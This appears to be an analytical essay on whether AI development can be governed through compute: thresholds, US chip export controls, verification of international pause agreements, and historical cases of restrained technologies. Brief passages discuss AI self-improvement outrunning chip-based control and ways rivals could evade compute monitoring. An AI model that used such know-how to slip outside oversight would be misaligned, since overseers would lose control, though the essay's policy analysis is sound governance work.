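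Expanding the supply of chips and electricity takes longer than writing code. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the computation used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but keeping up the past decade's rate depends on power stations, grid connections and chip factories that need permits and take years to build.

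Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that methods can improve quickly, but argue that AI's effects on society depend on adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Organisations have to redesign their work, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes, and learn where the system fails. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because the large gains came only after owners had rebuilt their plants around them. If AI spreads this slowly, legislators have much more time to act than they would if its effects kept pace with its capabilities.

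This seems right for hospitals, courts and most offices. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 18 billion dollars in two months, which is some evidence against it, since customers must have adopted AI quickly. But buying access is the easy part of adoption, and factories bought motors long before they reorganised around them.

The argument is much weaker for AI companies' own research and for harms that don't depend on the victims adopting AI. An AI company doesn't have to persuade a cautious customer before it uses its own model for research, and at Anthropic the share of such work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A bank that is slow to adopt AI can still be attacked by people who already use it. Amodei writes that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity.

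### Does acceleration mean lack of control?

People can control a process that is accelerating, as a driver does when pressing the pedal. People decide to order the chips, sign the electricity contracts, license the data, hire the researchers and approve the training run. They also decide how to divide the compute between research and customers. In the numerical scenario of Gan's model, half of a company's compute goes to making models more capable, and the rest goes to serving customers or to safety research. With compute quadrupling every year, a company that started a year late could follow the same path with an eighth of its compute. The technology does not require that share to be half. Anthropic says it would expect its figures on automated research to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development.

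Acceleration shortens the time available to notice a problem and respond to it. A rule that takes three years to write could once be expected to apply to models fairly similar to those its drafters had in mind. If progress runs at twice the old rate, models will change as much in those three years as they used to in six. This is a good reason to write rules that don't depend on the details of current models, or to give somebody the power to act quickly. It would be a reason to give up on regulation only if no rule could be quick or general enough.

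As long as AI progress depends on buying more chips every year, anyone who can stop the purchases can slow it down. Control would become harder if r turned out to be high enough for a company to keep improving its models with the chips it already had, because a freeze on new chips would then come too late. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, in which only compute limits the pace. Even in that scenario, the systems would run in particular buildings and use electricity that someone was billed for, but an outside authority would have to know what the chips were doing, not just how many there were.

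## Does the need for chips and data centres make AI controllable?

Governments can use the supply of chips to slow AI development only if they can track and limit that supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they can. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI at the time, so some support for the idea comes from within the industry.

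The argument begins with how chips differ from datasets and algorithms. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

### Four properties of compute

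Large amounts of compute are easy to detect. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023, roughly what 80,000 American homes consume. There must be many more now, since capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded 400 billion dollars in 2025 and the International Energy Agency expected it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). But data centres this large need planning permission and grid connections, and satellites can photograph them.

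Governments and suppliers can also withhold compute. Anyone who uses AI chips must own them or rent them from a cloud company, which can always disconnect a customer. Compute is also fairly simple to measure. Chips have published speeds and memory sizes, so an inspector who knows how many are in a building can work out the largest model its operator could train there in a given time. Researchers' talent is much harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control it.

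The remaining property is that very few companies make the most advanced chips:

| Stage | Main companies | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Manufacture of advanced chips for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | About 90% and 10% (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them |
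| Design of graphics processors for data centres | NVIDIA (United States) | Over 90% (2021–2023) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | A majority between them |

Sastry and colleagues collected the dated figures, and some have probably changed. In particular, NVIDIA's share of all AI chips is lower than its share of graphics processors, because Google and Amazon now design their own chips. But the manufacturing stages matter most for control and are the hardest for a newcomer to enter. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips that companies have already sold.

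All this applies far better to training AI than to using it. By Barnett's figures, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on only a few. Governments that want to use compute to control AI must therefore act before or during training. But Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

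### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models a law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the developer then has additional duties. California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

A company that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can calculate beforehand how much computation it will need. At six operations per parameter for each token, training will take 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. A regulator who knows the company's plans can do the same calculation. Neither can test the model's abilities at that stage, because the model doesn't exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute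 Governance* (2025) defends thresholds on these grounds, as an objective but indirect measure of risk that lets governments intervene early.

There is much less agreement on the right number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include thresholds. Their absolute limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The strictest limit would ban the model in the example, while the loosest would allow one trained with eighty times as much compute. The proposals differ because nobody knows at what amount of compute models become dangerous.

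Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Inspectors can estimate this speed from the number of chips, without knowing what the chips are doing. One proposal limits training to 10^27 FLOP and a cluster's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster running at full speed would take about 116 days to reach the training limit, roughly the length of the longest training runs today. A developer who secretly wanted to go far beyond that limit would have to run the cluster for years.

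### How quickly a threshold erodes

Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it halves every eight months, as Epoch AI once estimated, a tenfold reduction would take 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A developer could then reproduce a model that was once at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with only 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

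Barnett gathers more recent estimates, which range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to halve | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (the older estimate) | 8 months | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

The older calculation barely changes at the slow end of the range, but at the fast end a threshold would be out of date before most legislatures finished debating it.

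The range is so wide partly because efficiency is hard to observe. One method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find later models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less training compute. This needs reliable compute figures, which many companies no longer publish. It can also exaggerate progress when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, because the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss doesn't narrow the range either, because it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Sixtyfold is probably too high for a developer without a stronger model to distil, and threefold may well be too low given how much AI development sped up in 2026.

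A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, because frontier developers have kept increasing compute while using their efficiency gains to build better models. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, already above the EU's threshold, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs near 10^27. Meanwhile, a capable model from an efficient developer may fall below the threshold.

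The usual reply is that regulators can update the number. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and add other criteria, through a "delegated act", without putting a new law through the full legislative process. This avoids the slowness of legislatures, but regulators would still have to choose which way to move the threshold. Raising it keeps the law focused on the frontier, while lowering it keeps a particular dangerous capability covered but draws in more and more developers, including universities and small companies. Barnett points out that regulators can't keep lowering it forever, because if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, governments could no longer control it through compute. To postpone that day, Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing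 them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and most democracies would find it very hard to accept.

### Compute after training

A developer can also make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or giving it more compute when it answers. The last, called inference scaling, adds nothing to the training total, and none of the regimes the paper surveys attaches duties to it. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

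These gaps are large. Bornstein and Bedi estimate from the number of prompts OpenAI handles that the company uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer them, about as much as one of the largest training runs.

But computation after training still requires chips. If a model becomes dangerous only when it works on a problem for a very long time, or when thousands of copies work together, someone has to supply a large cluster. Barnett notes that such clusters might already be monitored. Inference scaling therefore weakens thresholds that count only training compute more than it weakens control of compute in general. A model that is dangerous on a handful of chips would be harder to control this way.

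### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make that case likely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a law made the leading companies hold back a dangerous capability, a developer the law didn't cover might publish a model with the same capability within a year.

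However, training an open-weight model near the frontier still takes a large cluster. A compute threshold therefore covers its developer as much as it covers OpenAI or Anthropic, provided the developer works in a country that enforces it. Since the best open-weight models now come from China, a threshold set by the EU or California has limited force over their training. To prevent a release, a government would need either China's cooperation or a way to keep the chips from Chinese developers.

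### Is compute a poor proxy for danger?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to regulating a general-purpose model as a whole. The same model can write a children's story, screen job applicants and produce computer code, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the whole model has to ignore those differences, so it relies on properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but have little to do with most harms. The resulting law is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would instead regulate uses and their effects, and use technical proxies sparingly. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, similarly calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

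This is clearly right for many harms. If an employer's software rejects qualified women, employment law can deal with the employer whether training the software took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26.

Rules about how AI is used are weaker when a single use can do enormous damage or when outsiders cannot see it. Sastry and colleagues give several examples. Thieves might steal a model and run it anywhere. A pathogen designed with AI could spread far beyond the laboratory that made it. A company might use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, when there are no customers to complain and no product to inspect. In such cases, regulators need to know about a model before anyone uses it, and a crude measure is better than none.

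How much the threshold's crudeness matters also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to test the model and report the results, a false alarm takes some staff time, but if the model is banned, the same mistake would be very expensive. *Beyond Training* sensibly concludes that thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look but cannot govern what happens after training.

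Another reply is to regulate companies, by requiring any firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research to have safety procedures for everything it builds. The rules would apply whether a capability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a longer answer, and they would also cover the company's internal use of its models. California already combines the two approaches by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. A small company with an unusually efficient method, or a good distilled copy, would escape a spending threshold. That seems acceptable for the next few years, because the few companies at the very frontier all spend heavily.

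Pachocki proposes limiting pretraining loss instead of compute. Companies would agree on limits to how low their loss could go, and would pass each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms can't weaken such a limit, because they lower the loss itself. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason. But Kaplan argues that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. A regulator also can't observe the loss from outside the building, so counting chips is still an easier check for a government that doesn't trust a company.

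### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The largest attempt to control AI through chips is the US effort to keep the most advanced ones from China. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips there. It cited military risks, and Bornstein and Bedi describe the goal as impeding China's development of AI. The government tightened the rules in each of the next two years. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026. The bureau had caused some of the confusion about its rules by issuing a much wider set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announcing four months later that it would not enforce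 them.

The Trump administration then changed direction several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the export limits, and three months later it let them resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid 25 percent of the proceeds to the United States. A rule put this into practice the next month. BIS, which had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, would now consider them case by case (Fenwick, *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Among other conditions, exporters had to show that the processing power they sent to China would be no more than half of what they shipped to customers in the United States (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License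 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, after Chinese companies had found that they could rent chips in a third country instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires data centres to have a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule came four years after the first controls, a long delay given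 how obvious the gap was.

### What the controls did to China's AI

A lot of restricted hardware reached China anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news item, reports an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that Chinese buyers obtained more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is around a million chips, enough by Barnett's figures for training to fill at least ten frontier-sized clusters if they could be gathered together. The estimate comes from one firm, and there are no public records of smuggling to check it against, so it could be well off. But US politicians take the problem seriously. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether the government does enough to enforce the controls, and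 on 3 December senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

Chinese developers also learned to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, combined mixture of experts with a method of compressing what the model holds in memory. Bornstein and Bedi credit DeepSeek with models that performed as well as frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and argue that the chip shortage gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to become efficient. This is plausible but hard to prove, because DeepSeek would have saved money by being efficient in any case. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

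Chinese models are only months behind, which may mean that the controls failed. But China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, so it might have caught up entirely without them. We can't tell which is true without knowing how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips. The policy also changed so often, and left remote access open for so long, that the past four years are a poor test of what consistent controls could achieve. The latest rule at least had an immediate effect on business. SemiAnalysis counts 12.6 billion dollars of AI cloud deals that companies have delayed or cancelled since it appeared.

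Even strict enforcement of chip controls may have modest results. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading power and a follower that starts six months behind and gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as a chip shortage might, extends this to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower extends it to 14.9 months. The numbers are illustrative, but if most of a follower's progress comes from copying, protecting algorithms and model weights from theft could be more useful than another round of chip controls.

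### Can rivals verify a limit on compute?

A country can use export controls to limit a rival that objects. If two countries agreed to limit themselves, each would want to check on the other, and compute looks like the best thing to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that governments declare their large clusters and what each has been used for, and that inspectors verify that permitted activities account for all of the computing. Inspectors could in principle track electricity or algorithms instead, but the paper describes chips as the less intrusive choice.

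*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates finding compute from checking that nobody is using it for a large training run. Factory and sales records help inspectors find compute, but smuggled chips leave no such records. Lax enforcement of export controls today could therefore make an agreement harder to verify later, because inspectors would worry about, for example, a million untracked chips.

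Researchers have only partly solved the technical problem of checking what known chips are doing. Ideally, monitoring would distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing anything else. Barnett suggests that if neither side trusted the monitoring, each could, as a last resort, switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be convincing, but both sides would lose everything the chips were earning. Distributed training adds to the difficulty because, as the methods improve, a developer might link many clusters over the internet, each too small to attract an inspection.

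Gan finds that if both powers stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, even good inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower that starts cheating later makes faster progress. A follower that cheated on the first day of the pause would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

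Gan then asks how much inspection would make cheating unattractive. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and undiscovered cheating at 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. The less time there is to discover cheating, the more intensive inspections must be to reach that chance. But neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, and at the assumed cost this allows at most 0.056 expected discoveries a month.

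| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. If both sides commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the assumed cost of inspection.

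These dates are not forecasts. Gan states that there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and strategic control, and the model assumes that overtaking a paused rival is a serious gain in itself, even if the rival would still finish first after restarting. The model also uses a loose standard of deterrence, under which a deterred country would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with cheating. Even if the dates are wrong, it seems sound to conclude that a pause that doesn't restrict chip purchases becomes easier to break every month.

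In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also capped the number of chips would stop it shrinking, and governments can track new chips more easily than any other part of the supply. Under the cap, the two countries would give up extra computing power that they could have used to serve customers.

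## Have rules ever stopped or redirected a useful technology?

Governments, ethics boards and scientists have held back several technologies worth billions of dollars a year, in some cases for about half a century. Prices and rules have also changed which technologies companies chose to invent. The record is therefore mixed, though many people think societies always end up building whatever is useful and so doubt that any country would accept a cap on chips for long.

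### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a promising technology. His essay on the project, Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), gives six kinds of cause for long delays:

- Nobody noticed the opportunity. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
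- Investors misread the law. For centuries the English neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
- Customers preferred something else. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, but petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring.
- A government forbade it. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years.
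- Officials fought each other. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices drew money elsewhere. Funding and hardware suited to symbolic AI, which works from hand-written rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades.

In a forum comment, Maas said the collection had about 160 candidate cases and warned, fairly, that many needed much more analysis. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle, so it isn't a case of restraint. The electric car probably lost mainly because the batteries of the time stored so little energy. Historians dispute whether the shoguns banned guns or only controlled who could make them.

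Projects that people considered and then dropped are better evidence. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early counterpart of the internet. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended an AI programme, the ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce "machines that think", and moved the money to more applied computing.

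Maas argues that any such list is too short, because the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed are better remembered than cancelled projects, some of which leave no public record. People who learn of a cancelled project tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, even when it was cancelled because of risk or cost.

He is probably right about memory, but the collection leaves out the tempting technologies that people went ahead with, and there must be thousands of those. We would have to count them too to learn how often restraint succeeds. The survey can refute the claim that societies never hold back a promising technology, but we can't use it to estimate how likely they are to hold back the next one.

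### Three expensive refusals

A few detailed cases may be more informative than a long list. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but did not, because of worries about harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Who stood to gain | What stood in the way | Since | Estimated value given up |
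|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities, governments, electricity users | Safety rules, referendums, protest movements | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) | Billions to tens of billions of dollars and thousands to tens of thousands of lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, the public | Ethics boards | 1974 | 1–10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |
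| Geoengineering | Large countries | Climate scientists, environmental groups | 1974 | 1–10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century |

Nuclear power, which once looked as inevitable as AI does now, has supplied about 20 percent of American electricity since the late 1980s. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8 percent by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

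AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, traces the slowdown in American nuclear construction to local protests, which stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s. The protesters never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The two reactors begun in Georgia in 2013 were the first started in the United States since 1978 that went on to operate.

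To estimate the cost, Heninger assumes that new reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Under looser rules, nuclear power might cost 20 dollars per megawatt-hour less than coal, which would save 16 billion dollars a year. The switch would also prevent 30 billion dollars of climate damage and about 20,000 deaths a year, since coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent to 20 percent between 2010 and 2022 while gas grew, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for recent years.

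Germany and Italy went further and closed working plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to shut every German reactor, and the last one stopped in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whom AI Impacts cites, estimated that closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year. They estimated the benefits from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion a year.

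Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government said that abandoning nuclear power had cost more than 50 billion euros. It planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

These decisions can be reversed, and AI has become a reason to reverse them. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the push to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation.

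In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect far fewer volunteers, which can give an answer in two months. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from COVID-19 vaccines, so they had good reason to want a quick answer, and a campaign group found 38,000 people willing to join a challenge trial.

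But American researchers need approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. Congress set up this system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one in which researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. A board gets the blame if a volunteer dies and almost no credit if a vaccine arrives early. Boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for malaria, cholera and other diseases, but the first one for COVID-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

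AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought the Covid vaccines forward by two months. It spreads the pandemic's economic cost to the United States (10 to 22 trillion dollars) and American deaths (1.1 to 1.4 million) evenly over 25 months, and assumes that an earlier vaccine would have removed two of those months. On this basis, challenge trials would have saved 0.8 to 1.8 trillion dollars and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic, gives only about 20,000 lives saved.

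The timetable is also doubtful. It requires researchers to finish their preparations by July 2020, including growing the virus to a medical standard and finding the right dose. The group says this takes at least eight months, so researchers would have had to start in late 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Another study, described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates a saving of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The ethics rules may well have led to many deaths, but the estimate in the trillions is a rough guess.

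Geoengineering is the cheapest of the three. Its best-known form would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The direct cost would be 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford, yet no country has tried it. AI Impacts attributes this largely to a lack of research. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in favour of studying it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers have since planned two outdoor experiments, but neither took place, partly because environmental groups campaigned against them. Governments won't use an untested method, and opponents object to testing it because it hasn't been shown to be safe. The taboo is still weakening, and in 2025 the British research agency ARIA funded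 a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

The very large totals exaggerate how tempted anyone was, because they include benefits that would have gone to others. A large country acting alone would gain roughly 10 billion dollars a year from geoengineering, or 0.1% to 1% of the worldwide benefit. Pfizer might have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived two months earlier. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Who captures the value is less uncertain with AI, because developers charge for access and keep the revenue.

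### Limits that let research continue

Biologists have also limited their own work, in ways closer to what most people now propose for AI. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people.

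About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with rules graded by risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary precautions. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the scientists postponed the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen. Meanwhile, the new company Genentech used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

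In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for seven months, until scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules. The research later gave rise to the biotechnology industry. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the work and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke its guidelines. The comparison with AI is limited because AI companies don't depend on government grants, and few people at Asilomar had investors expecting a return.

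Scientists have set a different limit on human germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed. More than seventy countries forbid this use. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui did it anyway, announcing the birth of edited twins in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. As of 2023, AI Impacts knew of nobody else who had done it.

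Laboratories continued to edit embryos without implanting them, and companies developed treatments that edit only a patient's own cells. Regulators approved the first of these, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023. People have given up fairly little because of the limit, since most couples who risk passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead.

### Does the history apply to AI?

Maas accepts that some of these technologies were never worthwhile, which would be a reason to dismiss those cases. He thinks people sometimes stopped because a technology looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and at other times because of treaties, public pressure or real concern about risk.

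Comparing countries helps separate the effects of policy on nuclear power from those of economics. American utilities cancelled many orders in the 1970s partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. But France faced the same oil crisis with much the same technology, and it gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Poor economics also can't easily explain why Italy and Germany closed operating plants, since most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant.

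Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, object that people could give up nuclear power easily because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who proposed tracking chips as they leave the factory.) They think nuclear weapons are a better test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They add that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

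Nuclear weapons support this argument only in part. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have the weapons today, and many more could build them. But some of the states that gave up their programmes had an American guarantee of protection, which is a kind of substitute for the weapons, and neither superpower disarmed. If AI is similar, persuading later countries to hold back will be much easier than persuading the first two.

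Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, complains that the Mechanize argument is unfalsifiable. Whenever people give up a technology, its defenders can reply that the technology offered no decisive advantage. They do something like this with human cloning, which they call a genuine counterexample and then set aside because its benefits would take decades to appear. Drago has a point, though "quick and overwhelming advantage" does make a testable prediction about AI. (Neither side is disinterested. The Mechanize essay ends by advertising for software engineers, and Drago co-founded an AI company himself.)

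Barnett and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. They argue that humanity cannot forgo a transformative technology, but allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate it. According to AI Impacts, Matthew Barnett has even argued that ordinary institutions might be able to pause AI research for fifty years, though not for a thousand. Few advocates of regulation are asking for anything close to fifty years.

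Others say that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the printing press, and that no society has held one of those back for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took roughly this view in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as long, since the first Turkish press in the Ottoman Empire opened in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg.

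In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas defends the use of such old cases against the objection that they tell us little about modern economies. He argues that nobody has found a principled way to exclude premodern societies from the evidence, although he agrees that we can learn more from recent societies similar to our own. The Ottoman case also illustrates the harm that waiting can do, so few governments would want to repeat it.

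Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are probably better comparisons for frontier AI than general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity. "General-purpose" describes how widely people use a technology once they have it, whereas the chance of restraint depends on who is developing it, what they need and who objects. Individual inventors and small workshops could work on printing or electricity, but frontier AI comes from a few companies with enormous budgets and visible data centres. Large companies expected good profits from genetically modified crops, and European governments still stopped approving new ones for several years from the late 1990s.

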